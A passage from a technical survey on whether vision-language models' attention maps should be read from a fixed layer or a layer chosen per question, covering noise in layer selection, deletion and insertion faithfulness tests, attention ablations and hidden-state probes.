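*Seeing Right but Saying Wrong* compares choosing DualPD's basic layer for each input with using a fixed layer. DualPD subtracts this layer's logits and does not read a map from it. Song and colleagues fixed the basic layer at different depths from 1 to 30 and measured accuracy on each dataset. Accuracy generally fell as the layer got deeper. Choosing the layer for each input beat most of the fixed choices, but some fixed layers did slightly better on certain datasets. Song and colleagues argue that the per-input choice is still preferable because a fixed layer needs careful tuning for each task.

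The comparison slightly favors fixed layers, because the best of many will tend to look good partly by chance. But a user with one kind of task could choose a fixed layer using separate data. Since shallow layers generally did better, a single early layer might also work well across all the datasets. Song and colleagues don't give an average over the datasets for any fixed layer, so we can't tell whether one would beat the per-input choice overall.

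The DoLA results show that selecting a layer for each input can help or hurt performance, depending on which layers are allowed. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, ordinary decoding averaged 55.53% over six datasets. DoLA lowered this to 54.35% when selecting from all layers, but raised it to 55.90% when restricted to layers 0 to 15.

*SAGE* (2026) shows that a fixed layer chosen without labels can also work well. The method increases attention to a target region at one layer. For LLaVA-1.5, it uses layer 24 on all benchmarks because that layer had the lowest values on two measures: how much the attention sinks overlap between prompts, and how strongly a single component dominates the attention. Accuracy rose from 44.0% to 54.6% on TextVQA and from 57.1% to 62.3% on GQA, with small changes on four other benchmarks. The gain disappeared when the method emphasised randomly selected visual tokens instead, so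 the gain depends on what the region contains. *SAGE* doesn't compare layer 24 with a per-input choice, which might still give better results.

### Why the results need not conflict

Zhu and colleagues compared VAQ with a single fixed layer, while Fu and colleagues compared it with a weighted mixture of layers. Their results are consistent if a mixture is better than one layer chosen per question, and choosing a layer per question is better than always using layer 14.

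This explanation doesn't fully account for the QCTS and WhereBits results. QCTS beat the best fixed layer on GQA, but with the WhereBits map, a single fixed layer usually beat the per-question weights. The type of map plausibly explains the difference. QCTS chooses among maps of plain attention, in which sinks can hide the object at some layers, so avoiding a bad layer matters a lot. The WhereBits map largely cancels sinks and can locate the object at more layers, so there is less to gain from per-question selection.

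Fu and colleagues' COCO questions are also less varied than those in GQA and TextVQA. Most ask whether an object is present, as POPE's do, and VAQ chose layer 14 for most POPE questions. If nearly all questions favour the same layer, per-question selection can't add much, so we would expect a near tie on COCO.

The studies also differ in which tokens they read and how they score the result. QCTS averages attention over the question's tokens, while Fu and colleagues read the last token of the prompt, and the best layer may vary more with one choice than with the other. Pointing accuracy depends only on the highest point of a map. Pruning depends on whether the important patches are among the dozens or hundreds kept, and cropping on whether they fall inside a large window. A layer-selection rule can therefore improve results on one of these tasks without improving the others.

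The table shows which choices each study compared using its own kind of map.

| | One fixed layer | Fixed mixture of layers | One layer per question | Mixture per question | Oracle layer per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, plain attention | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zhu and colleagues, increases | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Fu and colleagues, increases | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
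| Fu and colleagues, log-ratios | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

None of these studies compares all the main options on the same maps, and none tests QCTS against a layer prior. The most useful experiment would compare the best fixed layer, a layer prior, QCTS and the oracle layer on the GQA pairs, first with plain attention and then with log-ratio maps. The fixed layer and the prior should come from questions not used in the comparison. A prior that each question's own response can adjust is also worth testing, since the COCO results suggest that the prior and the response both contain useful information.

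## Why the best layer varies: real differences and measurement noise

When two questions have different best layers, the model may really use different depths to answer them. Or several layers may be about equally good, and small errors in their scores determine which one ranks first. Choosing a layer for each question can help only when the differences are real.

Noise here means anything that changes a layer's score without changing what the score should measure, such as the choice between two wordings of one question, the exact crop of a photograph, or a box that someone drew a little too wide. It doesn't mean randomness inside the model, because a model that gets the same input twice computes essentially the same attention.

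### Question complexity

Zhu and colleagues attribute the variation to complexity. In their account, when a question needs several steps, the model first attends to prominent but irrelevant regions and settles on the right one only in deeper layers. They show attention maps for one simple and one complex question that follow this pattern. Their broader evidence is a comparison of the layers that VAQ chooses on three benchmarks:

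| | POPE | TextVQA | A-OKVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the questions need | Recognising whether an object is present | Finding and reading text | Reasoning or outside knowledge |
| Answer | Yes or no | Often 2 to 4 tokens | Free answer, no options given |
| Layers VAQ chooses | Overwhelmingly layer 14 | Layer 14 most often, but many later ones | Later ones more often than on POPE |

They also averaged each layer's VAQ score over the questions. On POPE, the average has a sharp spike at layer 14. On A-OKVQA, it is broader and generally higher in the later layers.

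These are differences between datasets, which vary not only in complexity but also in their images, the size of the relevant region, and the length and wording of their questions. The answer format could matter too, because VAQ measures attention at the position where the model predicts the first token of its answer. That token is normally "yes" or "no" on POPE but could be almost anything on A-OKVQA.

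The broad average on A-OKVQA is also ambiguous. Each question could have a sharp peak at a different layer, which would support the complexity explanation. Or all the questions could have the same broad profile, with many layers nearly tied on each one, so that small errors would spread VAQ's choices over those layers.

A cleaner test would vary only the number of steps and keep the image, the object and the answer format the same, for example by asking "Is there a red cup?" and "Is there a red cup to the left of the lamp?" about the same photograph. Zhu and colleagues don't report such a comparison, so their results fit the complexity explanation but don't rule out others.

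### Target size, wording and answer format

Target size is easier to examine, because V* Bench has far smaller targets than the other datasets. Fu and colleagues sorted each model's questions into thirds by target size. In the middle third, the median target covered 14.6% of the visual tokens on COCO and 1.0% on V*. Yet in four of the five models tested on both datasets, the layer that is best on average differs by at most one layer between the two. The exception, SmolVLM-500M, can hardly find the V* objects.

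Changing the image resolution gave a similar result. Enlarging the input images of the two Qwen3-VL models from 448 to 896 pixels a side gave each object four times as many visual tokens, but the three layers with the most weight in the layer prior stayed the same in both models. The layer scores at the two resolutions had a rank correlation of 0.98 or 0.99.

Object size clearly affects accuracy. With the same layer weights for all questions, WhereBits pointed correctly for 60% of the smallest third of COCO objects and 83% of the largest third. But large objects are also easier to hit by chance, and Fu and colleagues don't give the best layer for each size group, so we can't tell from these results whether small objects need a different layer.

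Object size could also make the best layer seem to vary. A measure such as ROI-NSS averages attention inside a box. On LLaVA-1.5's grid of 576 patches, a box covering 14.6% of the image contains about 84 patches, and one covering 1.0% contains about 6. If each patch had an independent error, the average over the small box would have an error nearly four times as large. The apparent best layer could then vary more for small objects even if the model processed them in the same layers.

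The evidence for an effect of wording is better. Fu and colleagues estimated layer priors from different sets of questions and tested each prior on COCO. With priors from RefCOCO questions, which ask where something is, pointing accuracy fell from 0.718 to 0.646 for SmolVLM-500M and from 0.819 to 0.753 for Qwen3-VL-2B. It hardly changed for SmolVLM-256M and Qwen3-VL-8B. Which layers respond most therefore depends somewhat on the set of questions, at least in some models. This could also explain part of the variation in InternVL3-1B, which locates objects in two separate ranges of layers. But the objects and photographs also differed between the sets, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

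Answer format seems less important for localisation. On RefCOCO, the models began 47% of their answers with a function word such as "The" or "On", and the others with a more informative word such as "left". Using fixed layer weights, WhereBits pointed correctly for 68% of the first group and 67% of the second. We would expect a larger gap if the two groups needed very different layers. However, the questions were all of the same type, so the best layers could still differ between yes-or-no questions and open ones.

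### Processing in stages

The complexity explanation would be more convincing if models were known to work through a question in stages, with later steps in later layers. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, found that BERT, an older language model, handles parts of speech first, then grammar, and later which expressions refer to the same thing. This order held on average, but on individual sentences BERT could put off an ambiguous decision or revise an earlier one using information from higher layers.

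*Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) introduced a related measure, prediction depth, which is the layer by which a network has effectively settled on its final prediction for an input. Difficult examples take more layers to settle than easy ones, which need only a few. But a model could attend to the right part of an image well before its answer becomes stable.

Questions that combine two facts give more direct evidence of stages. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) gave six text models prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To answer, a model has to work out that the performer is John Lennon and then that his spouse is Yoko Ono. The researchers removed prompts that a model could complete with part of the information missing, since these might not need both steps.

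They then looked for the two names in the hidden states by copying a hidden state from the original prompt into a second prompt that makes the model describe whatever the hidden state represents. In LLaMA 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the intermediate name first appeared at layer 8.9 on average, at the last token of the words describing the performer. The final answer first appeared at layer 16.2 on average, at the end of the prompt. These averages cover only the cases where the name appeared, which were 56% of the correctly answered prompts for the intermediate name and 73% for the final answer.

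The answer also tended to appear later when the model got the full prompt wrong. In LLaMA 3 70B, which has 80 layers, the average layer rose from 30.7 to 35.9. Three other models had the same pattern, one had no difference, and another had a small difference in the opposite direction. So depth can vary even between questions with the same number of steps.

If vision-language models work similarly, a question can have more than one useful layer. Asked "What colour is the cup next to the lamp?", a model might attend to the lamp at layer 11 and the cup at layer 15. The best layer would then depend on which object the labelled box surrounds, and no single layer's map would show all the evidence the model uses.

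Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) report a contrary result in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, based mostly on Llama 3.1 70B. They argued that if models solve problems step by step across layers, problems with more steps should use deeper layers. To test this, they skipped one layer at a time for the first part of a text and measured how much the computation changed for the tokens that followed. They then averaged the layer numbers, weighted by these changes, to get a depth score. This score didn't depend on the difficulty of mathematics problems or on the number of facts that a question combined.

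Csordás and colleagues also examined individual prompts in Llama 3.1 8B. At each layer, they replaced one token's hidden state with an uninformative average and checked whether the answer changed. In an arithmetic problem, every term mattered until about the middle of the network, and the terms for later steps didn't stay important for longer than those for earlier steps. They conclude that the model wasn't building later steps on earlier ones. They call the result for a two-fact question "somewhat less clear", but the second half of the network contributed little there too.

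*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) supports the finding that models underuse their later layers. It covers Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained for reasoning. However, it calls for better-validated measures of depth.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. In LLaMA 2 7B, both names typically appear by about the middle of the network, so two steps can fit into the first half, which Csordás and colleagues found most important for later computation. Biran and colleagues also show only that one step tends to come before another within a question, while Csordás and colleagues compare different questions and show that those with more steps don't use deeper layers on average. The complexity explanation requires something like a shift to deeper layers as the number of steps grows, so the evidence from text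 models is against it, though none of these experiments measured attention over an image.

### How noise can move the best layer

Suppose that all 32 layers of a model are equally good for a question, and that each layer's measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Let Φ(*z*) be the chance that one error is below *z*. The chance that all 32 are below *z* is then

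$$P(\text{largest error} < z) = \Phi(z)^{32}$$

The largest error has a median of about 2.02 standard deviations and a mean of about 2.07. The apparent best layer therefore looks, on average, about 2.07 standard deviations better than it is. If we measured again with fresh errors, its expected score would fall to the level of the others, and it would have only a 1 in 32 chance of ranking first again.

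If layers 8 to 24 were equally good and the rest clearly worse, each of these 17 layers would appear best equally often, and the apparent best layer would be 4.5 layers from layer 14 on average. Sun and colleagues measured an average of 4.6 on GQA. The distance alone is therefore no evidence that the best layer really varies between inputs.

But the same assumption predicts that layer 14 would appear best for only 5.9% of the questions, and it appeared best for 22.8%. It also predicts that layer 14 would score no higher on average than a randomly chosen layer from this range, but layer 14 had an ROI-NSS of 2.056, compared with 1.210 for a random layer. So the layers are not all equally good. A more plausible version of the noise explanation is that a few layers, some of them far from layer 14, are nearly tied on many questions. This would fit with the pruning experiment, in which imitating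 layer 11, 14 or 24 gave almost the same average performance.

Errors in real models are not independent. Each layer adds to the hidden states it receives, so an odd phrase that affects layer 13 will probably affect layer 14 in a similar way. If every pair of layers has errors with a correlation of *ρ*, the expected largest error becomes

$$2.07\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

measured relative to the layers' true common score. At *ρ* = 0.75, it is only 1.03, because the shared part of the error raises or lowers all layers together and doesn't affect which one is highest. It is more realistic to assume that errors are similar mainly in neighbouring layers. If the 32 layers formed eight groups of four, with identical errors within each group, the expected largest error would be 1.42. Noise would still matter, and it could move the apparent best layer from one group to a distant one.

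Selecting the highest score makes oracle results look too good even when the layers are not equal. For any set of measured scores *s*(ℓ),

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\ell} s(\ell)\right] \geq \max_{\ell}\, \mathbb{E}\left[s(\ell)\right]$$

The left side is the average score when the oracle picks the highest-scoring layer after each measurement. The right side is the score of the one layer that is best on average over the errors. An oracle's gain over a fixed layer therefore includes both real differences between layers and measurement errors that happened to favor the chosen layer, and is an upper bound on the gain a selection rule could achieve. The same applies to oracle gains in steering experiments.

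Biran and colleagues took prompts that a model had answered incorrectly, copied a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one, and let the model continue from there. In up to 66% of cases, at least one pair of layers led to the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so some of these successes could be luck, and the experiment doesn't provide a way to find the right pair without knowing the answer.

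### When an average beats measuring the question itself

Because of measurement noise, using one fixed layer can work better than choosing a layer for each question, even when the best layer really does vary. Suppose layer A is 1 point better than layer B on average, and this advantage varies between questions with a standard deviation of 1 point. Layer B is then truly better for about 16% of the questions. The table shows the average gain over always using layer B for different amounts of measurement error on a single question.

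| Standard deviation of the error | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use layer A | 1.00 | **1.00** | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Use the layer that measures better on this question | 1.08 | 1.05 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Combine the measurement with the average | 1.08 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 1.00 |

With a perfect measurement, choosing a layer for each question gains only 0.08 points over always using layer A, because layer B is rarely much better. Once the measurement error is as large as the real variation, always using layer A is better. We can estimate layer A's average advantage with very little error, because averaging independent errors reduces them by a factor of the square root of the number of questions.

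The last row uses both sources of information. If *M* is the measured advantage of layer A on this question, a better estimate of the true advantage is

$$1 + r\,(M-1), \qquad r = \frac{\sigma_{\text{real}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{real}}^2+\sigma_{\text{error}}^2}$$

where *r*, the reliability, is the share of the variation between questions that is real. A reliable measurement gets nearly full weight, while an unreliable one hardly changes the average. This combination does at least as well as always using layer A, provided that *r* is known.

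The COCO results of Fu and colleagues suggest that *r* is above zero but probably not high. A question's own response was a better guide to its layers than one other random question in all six models, but it was only about as good as ten random questions. The advantage over one other question may come partly from the image, because the other question is usually about a different photograph.

Averaging over layers can reduce errors too. In five of the 12 combinations of a model with COCO or RefCOCO, the WhereBits mixture beat each individual layer of its own map, even though Fu and colleagues used the test questions to pick the best layer. With plain attention, Sun and colleagues found instead that averaging the two layers with the largest divergence reduced the pruned model's performance. If those two layers had been equally good apart from noise, averaging them should have helped or made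 no difference. The drop is some evidence that the divergence reflects real differences, but it was only 0.7 points and came from one comparison.

### Checks that could separate the explanations

The most direct check would compare the layers that a selection rule chooses for two paraphrases, such as "What colour is the cup?" and "Which colour does the cup have?", asked about the same photograph. The control would be two questions about different objects in that photograph. If the chosen layers agree no more often for paraphrases than for different questions, we can learn little from the variation about what the question means.

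Comparing whole score profiles would give more information than comparing only the top layers. One could subtract each layer's average over all questions and correlate the remaining scores between the two wordings. If the errors in the two wordings are independent and equally large, this correlation estimates *r*. Zhu and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and Fu and colleagues do not report such a test.

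Another check is to choose a layer with one measurement and score it with another. The GQA test of QCTS comes closest to this, because QCTS chooses by divergence, without the boxes that define the oracle layer. QCTS matched the oracle layer about twice as often as layer 14 did. If the oracle layer were random from question to question, no rule could match it more often than always choosing the most common layer would, so the result is hard to explain with errors that affect only the box measure.

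But both measures use the same attention map. If an unimportant word happens to draw attention to the boat at layer 11, the divergence and the ROI-NSS may both rise there. The two measures would then agree on a layer that would not be chosen if the question were paraphrased. A stricter test would choose the layer using one wording of the question and score it using another. It would also show how much of QCTS's gain over layer 14 remains when the wording changes.

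One could also run QCTS and VAQ on the same questions and count how often they choose the same layer. If both rules favor one layer, they will often agree by chance. For example, if each chose layer 14 for 70% of the questions and spread its other choices widely, they would agree about half the time by chance. An observed agreement of 60% would then be only a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Fu and colleagues ran VAQ and their own per-question rule on the same questions, but they report the maps' pointing accuracy, not how often the two rules chose the same layer.

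Small changes to a rule can have large effects. When Fu and colleagues rescaled each head's attention on the image to add up to 1 before applying VAQ, average pointing accuracy fell from 0.486 to 0.327 on COCO but rose from 0.050 to 0.131 on V*. The rescaling changes both the chosen layer and its map, so we can't attribute these changes in accuracy to layer selection alone.

A layer choice that stays the same when the question is paraphrased might still reflect an accident of one model's training. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* examines how consistent prediction depth is between networks with different random seeds and architectures. A similar test would be to train two copies of a small vision-language model from different seeds and compare which questions favour deeper layers in each. If largely the same questions did so in both, something about those questions would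 have to explain the difference in depth.

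## Removing image regions: whether the chosen layer shows what the answer depends on

Comparing attention maps with each other or with labelled boxes doesn't show whether the model uses what it attends to. A layer's attention can change with the question without falling on the right object, and it can fall on the right object without affecting the answer. For example, a model asked the colour of a banana in a photograph may attend to the banana but answer "yellow" from memory.

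To find out what an answer depends on, researchers have to change something, usually by hiding part of the image, and see whether the answer changes. *Look at Where You Think* (2026) reports that hiding the labelled region lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy by 22.1 points more than hiding an equal area elsewhere. The labelled region therefore often matters, but a map that highlights it may still omit other things the answer depends on.

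### Deletion and insertion

Fu and colleagues evaluate maps with deletion and insertion tests. They divide the image into cells, one for each visual token. In the deletion test, they hide the cells in order, from the highest score on the map to the lowest. In the insertion test, they start with every cell hidden and reveal them in the same order. They hide a cell by painting it gray or replacing it with a blurred copy.

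At eight points between the full and the fully hidden image, they record the probability *p* of the first token of the model's original answer. They use this token even if the original answer was wrong, because the test is about what the answer depends on and not whether it is correct. If *f* is the fraction of cells hidden or revealed so far, the map's score is

$$S = \int_0^1 \left(p_{\text{insertion}}(f) - p_{\text{deletion}}(f)\right) df$$

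In an invented example, the answer "yes" has a probability of 0.9 with the full image and 0.5 with everything hidden, and only the tenth of the image that shows the object matters. If a map ranks that tenth first, the probability quickly falls to 0.5 during deletion and rises to 0.9 during insertion. The area under the curve is 0.52 for deletion and 0.88 for insertion, and the score is the difference, 0.36. A map that ranks the object last gets −0.36, and random orders average about 0. The score can't exceed 0.4 here, the difference between the probabilities with and without the image, so a model that would mostly answer "yes" without the image gets low scores with any map. Scores are therefore easier to compare between maps than between models.

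A map could also score well just by favoring detailed areas, which tend to contain objects. To check this, Fu and colleagues recalculated every score with *f* as the share of the image's compressed file size instead of the share of its cells. Detailed cells take up more of the file, so a map that favors them reaches a given *f* with fewer cells. As a control, they ranked cells by detail alone. This order scored well above random when they counted cells and below random when they counted file size.

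### Fixed and per-question weights on COCO

Fu and colleagues ran the test on COCO with six models, using gray cells for all six and blurred cells for four. WhereBits had a mean rank of 1.1 over these ten settings, both when they counted cells and when they measured file size. The table shows the gray-cell scores, counted by cells and multiplied by 100.

| Model | WhereBits, layer prior | WhereBits, layers per question | ViCrop, tuned layer | Random order |
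|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM-256M | 23.5 | 23.2 | 17.9 | −1.9 |
| SmolVLM-500M | 36.5 | 37.2 | 34.2 | 1.6 |
| InternVL3-1B | 21.4 | 20.5 | 16.7 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 39.5 | 39.3 | 38.0 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 39.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 3.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 35.6 | 34.5 | 28.1 | 3.5 |

The first two columns differ only in their layer weights. Their scores differ by at most 1.1 points, and no difference is statistically significant, whether the cells are gray or blurred and with either way of counting. Choosing layers per question therefore had no measurable effect on how well the map showed what the answer depended on. It also made little difference to pointing accuracy on COCO.

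The WhereBits columns can't be compared with the ViCrop column in this way, because ViCrop uses a different map as well as a different layer. But a map that points more accurately can score lower on deletion and insertion. For InternVL3-1B, ViCrop's tuned layer points to the right object for 58.8% of the questions and WhereBits for 46.3%, yet WhereBits has the higher deletion and insertion score. Unlike pointing accuracy, deletion and insertion depend on the order of all the cells.

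These COCO questions are simple, and every object they mention is in the picture. The test covers only the first token of each answer, which is usually the whole answer here but would be only the beginning of a longer one.

### The reversal on TextVQA

The ranking differed for questions about text in images. Fu and colleagues tested three small models on 200 TextVQA questions each, with gray and blurred cells and both ways of counting, for 12 settings in total. Chefer relevance, one of the maps they compared, multiplies attention by its estimated effect on the answer and combines all layers.

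| Map | Mean rank, counting cells | Mean rank, counting file size |
|---|---|---|
| CARVE | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| ViCrop, all layers averaged | 3.00 | 4.17 |
| Plain attention, all layers averaged | 3.67 | 2.00 |
| Chefer relevance | 3.83 | 3.00 |
| WhereBits | 4.50 | 5.17 |
| ViCrop, tuned layer | 4.50 | 5.33 |
| Detailed cells first | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Random order | 8.00 | 8.00 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, CARVE was significantly better than WhereBits in eight of the 12 settings. ViCrop with all layers was not significantly better in any. Most surprisingly, plain attention was significantly worse than WhereBits on COCO in all 16 settings that Fu and colleagues tested.

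A second test on TextVQA gave similar results. Cropping with the plain attention map raised average accuracy from 56.4% to 63.2%, compared with 62.3% for WhereBits and 64.1% for CARVE. Sinks seem to do less damage on these images than on V* Bench. The plain-attention crop fell in a corner for 5% to 46% of TextVQA questions, depending on the model, but for 98% to 100% of V* Bench questions in four of five models.

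Fu and colleagues point out that the four leading maps keep the total amount of attention in their scores, whereas WhereBits divides it out, but they leave the cause of the ranking open. The total can't easily explain the whole ranking, because ViCrop's tuned layer ranks below the version that averages all layers, even though both use the same ratio. The four leading maps also spread their weight over many layers, while WhereBits concentrates on a few and the tuned ViCrop map uses only one. Reading a sign may draw on information from several layers. Testing WhereBits with equal layer weights on TextVQA would help separate these explanations.

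This test didn't include the per-question version of WhereBits, although VAQ's lead over layer 14 on TextVQA suggests that choosing layers per question could matter more on this dataset. Sun and colleagues' pruning experiment, which resembles an insertion test stopped at one point, is the best available evidence that choosing layers per question helps find what answers depend on. In that experiment, QCTS did slightly better than the best fixed layer, though part of its lead may come from differences between benchmarks.

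### When hiding the attended region changes little

*AnswerMap* (2026) applies a simpler deletion test to plain attention in Qwen3-VL-4B. It selects the best layer once, using 200 labelled examples, and keeps that layer for every question. It then divides each image into 64 cells, paints over the eight with the most attention, and counts how many correct answers change.

| Region hidden | TextVQA | GQA |
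|---|---|---|
| Highest attention, best fixed layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Highest attention, last layer | 18.3% | 4.2% |
| Highest scores on the *AnswerMap* map | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Random cells | 8.2% | 4.5% |

The third row comes from a method that doesn't use attention. It gives the model one strip of the image at a time and prompts it to say whether the strip contains what the question is about. The high numbers in this row show that many answers depend on a small part of the image, and that the attention maps mostly missed that part. On GQA, hiding the cells with the most attention did no more harm than hiding random ones.

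Using the best layer instead of the last layer made little difference here. That isn't strong evidence against choosing layers carefully, because the "best" layer was poor too. When the model was asked to point at an object, the attention at that point was usually lower than at a random point. Attention sinks are a likely reason. A map that compares two prompts might do much better, but *AnswerMap* doesn't test one.

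Hiding a region can also leave the answer unchanged because the rest of the image contains the same information. If a shop's name appears on both the door and the window, hiding only one leaves the answer unchanged, even if the model uses both. Insertion handles this case better, since revealing one copy is enough to restore the answer.

A map's faithfulness, meaning how closely it matches what the answer depends on, also seems to vary between inputs. *AnswerMap* attributes this finding to *Visual Attention Faithfulness in Vision-Language Models Is Heterogeneous* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026). For many inputs, no single region that the model attended to was necessary for the answer. Choosing a layer per question could help with these inputs only if another layer had a more faithful map. If the image contains the same information twice, or the model answers from memory, no single region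 will be necessary, whichever layer is chosen.

Attention can be very faithful in a model trained to find the evidence. In *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026), hiding the regions such a model attended to lowered its accuracy on V* Bench from 83.8% to 36.5%, about chance level. Hiding the same number of random regions lowered it only to 77.7%.

### From the region to the layer

Changing the image changes the input to every layer, so even if hiding the cup changes the answer, the model may have got its information about the cup from a different layer than the one whose map we used. To test the layer itself, researchers have to change its attention while leaving the image alone.

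Doubts about whether attention explains a model's output predate these models. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace showed that text classifiers could often make the same prediction with very different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that such alternatives don't rule out the model's actual weights as an explanation.

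Fu and colleagues prove a limit on how much a head's output can change when the question redirects its attention. As before, *m* is the head's total attention on the image, and *P*<sup>*g*</sup> and *P*<sup>*t*</sup> are the shares of each visual token under the generic prompt and the question. Let *v*<sub>*n*</sub> be the projected vector that token *n* supplies to the head, and let *V* be an upper limit on the length of these vectors. If *m* stays the same, the output changes by

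$$\Delta = m\sum_n \left(P^{t}(n)-P^{g}(n)\right)v_n$$

The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, which gives the first step below. The second step is Pinsker's inequality, which limits the total difference between two distributions by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, here in bits:

$$\|\Delta\| \;\le\; mV\sum_n\left|P^{t}(n)-P^{g}(n)\right| \;\le\; mV\sqrt{2\ln 2\cdot \mathrm{KL}(P^{t}\,\|\,P^{g})}$$

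Suppose a head puts half its attention on an image with four visual tokens, and the question changes the tokens' shares of that attention from 0.25 each to 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.64 bits, so the output can change by at most 0.47*V*. If all four tokens supply the same vector, the output doesn't change. If all four vectors have length *V* but the first points in the opposite direction to the other three, the output changes by 0.45*V*.

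A small divergence therefore guarantees that redirecting attention has little effect on the head's output. A large divergence makes a large effect possible, but the change in output could still be close to zero, and it might not affect later layers.

Fu and colleagues blocked attention from the last prompt token to the image in selected heads, using 120 COCO questions per model. Blocking the 5% of heads with the most weight in WhereBits reduced the probability of the original first token to between 52% and 93% of its original value, depending on the model. Blocking random heads never reduced it below 97%. In five of the six models, blocking the three whole layers with the highest prior weights did more harm than blocking three random layers.

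The layers that WhereBits selects therefore usually affect the answer, but the heads that locate objects best are not always those with the largest effect. Blocking the heads with the most total attention on the image did more harm than blocking the WhereBits heads in 12 of 18 comparisons, although total attention is a very poor guide to where objects are. The test is somewhat biased toward the heads with high total attention, because blocking a head removes all its attention on the image, not just the part that the question redirected.

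*Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) ranked attention heads by their attention to the target, then blocked the highest-ranked ones in four models. Accuracy at locating objects fell much more when the ranking used attention from the answer's tokens than from the question's tokens. QCTS uses attention from the question's tokens, so it may be choosing layers by attention that matters less for the answer.

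*Attend to Evidence* (2026) reduced the attention on the labelled evidence at one layer and moved it to other visual tokens. As a control, it removed an equal amount of attention from tokens outside the evidence. The same experiment could test per-question selection if it were run both at the layer QCTS chooses for each question and at layer 14. If the chosen layer matters more for the answer, interfering with it should change more answers than interfering with layer 14.

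### Right region, wrong answer

A model can also attend to the right evidence and still answer wrongly. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, compared attention inside and outside labelled evidence regions for both correct and incorrect answers. In the deeper layers, attention was higher inside these regions in both cases. They found this in several model families, including LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL.

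Liu and colleagues conclude that the models often perceive the evidence but fail to use it. They suggest this happens partly because familiar word combinations can override the image. In one example, a model wrongly connected "logitech" with "nano receiver", probably because the two often appear together in text. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports similar failures in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which attended to the right parts of altered pictures, such as those of three-legged animals, but often still gave a wrong answer.

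However, attending to a region doesn't prove that the model has recognized what is in it. If the image encoder has blurred a small word, a layer can attend to the right patch and still get too little information to identify the word.

Liu and colleagues also used the attention to improve answers. They chose the best 10% of layers once per model, using about 100 labelled images, then averaged these layers' attention and highlighted the resulting image region. This consistently improved accuracy, so the models could use the evidence in at least some of the questions they had got wrong, and a fixed group of layers was good enough to find it.

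Attention maps are much less useful than hidden states for predicting whether an answer is right. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a classifier trained on the attention of all 32 layers of one model predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.725, compared with 0.956 from a single hidden state.

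## Probes on hidden states: what a fixed layer can miss

An attention map shows what one layer is doing, while a hidden state contains what all the layers so far have added. Suppose a question makes the model attend to a cup at layer 11. The attention map at layer 14 may no longer show the cup, but the hidden state at layer 14, or even layer 20, may still encode the cup's colour. The most responsive layer can therefore vary a lot between questions without much affecting a probe that reads hidden states at a fixed layer.

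### Information can outlast the attention that fetched it

Let *d*<sup>*j*</sup> be what layer *j* adds to a token's hidden state. If a linear probe with weights *w* could already read some property after layer *k*, its score at a later layer ℓ is

$$w\cdot x^{\ell} + b = \left(w\cdot x^{k} + b\right) + \sum_{j=k+1}^{\ell} w\cdot d^{j}$$

The score stays the same unless later layers add something along *w*. *Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes the hidden state, which indicates whether a feature is present, from the addition *d*, which indicates whether a layer is writing that feature. A probe trained on a single layer's *d* would lose the benefit of persistence and could be as sensitive to the choice of layer as an attention map.

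Suppose that a probe can read the property for input *i* at any layer from *a*<sub>*i*</sub> to *b*<sub>*i*</sub>. One fixed layer works for every input if

$$\max_i a_i \le \min_i b_i$$

If a probe works at layers 10 to 24 for one question and 18 to 30 for another, any layer from 18 to 24 works for both, even if their best layers differ. Attention maps may have much narrower ranges, which would make an overlap less likely.

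The probe also has to read the right token, because information that attention adds at the last prompt token can reach only later tokens that attend to it.

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) tests whether models can count repeated tokens. In Llama-3.2-3B, linear probes recovered the correct count with an *R*² (the share of variation explained) above 0.99 in the early and middle layers and of 0.93 at the last layer. Three of the five models gave wrong answers, which became dominant only at 85% to 93% of the network's depth. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that, in five models, judgments such as whether someone acted intentionally became easier to read up to the middle layers and generally remained readable afterwards.

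These studies train a new probe at each layer, so their results don't show whether the information stays in place or later layers keep rewriting it. That doesn't matter for a fixed probe, which only needs the information at its own layer. But neither study tracks an object from the layer where attention to it peaks into later hidden states, so for questions about images, the persistence argument is still an inference.

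Classifiers perform better with hidden states than with attention weights as inputs in almost all the language models that *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) covers, which matches the result for vision-language models.

### When a fixed probe fails

A probe at a fixed layer misses information that becomes readable only at later layers. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examines models partway through writing out their reasoning. In one experiment, the answer that the model was about to mention next became readable only from layer 20, so a probe at layer 14 would have missed it. Accuracy was 91% at layer 20 and 97% at layer 28.

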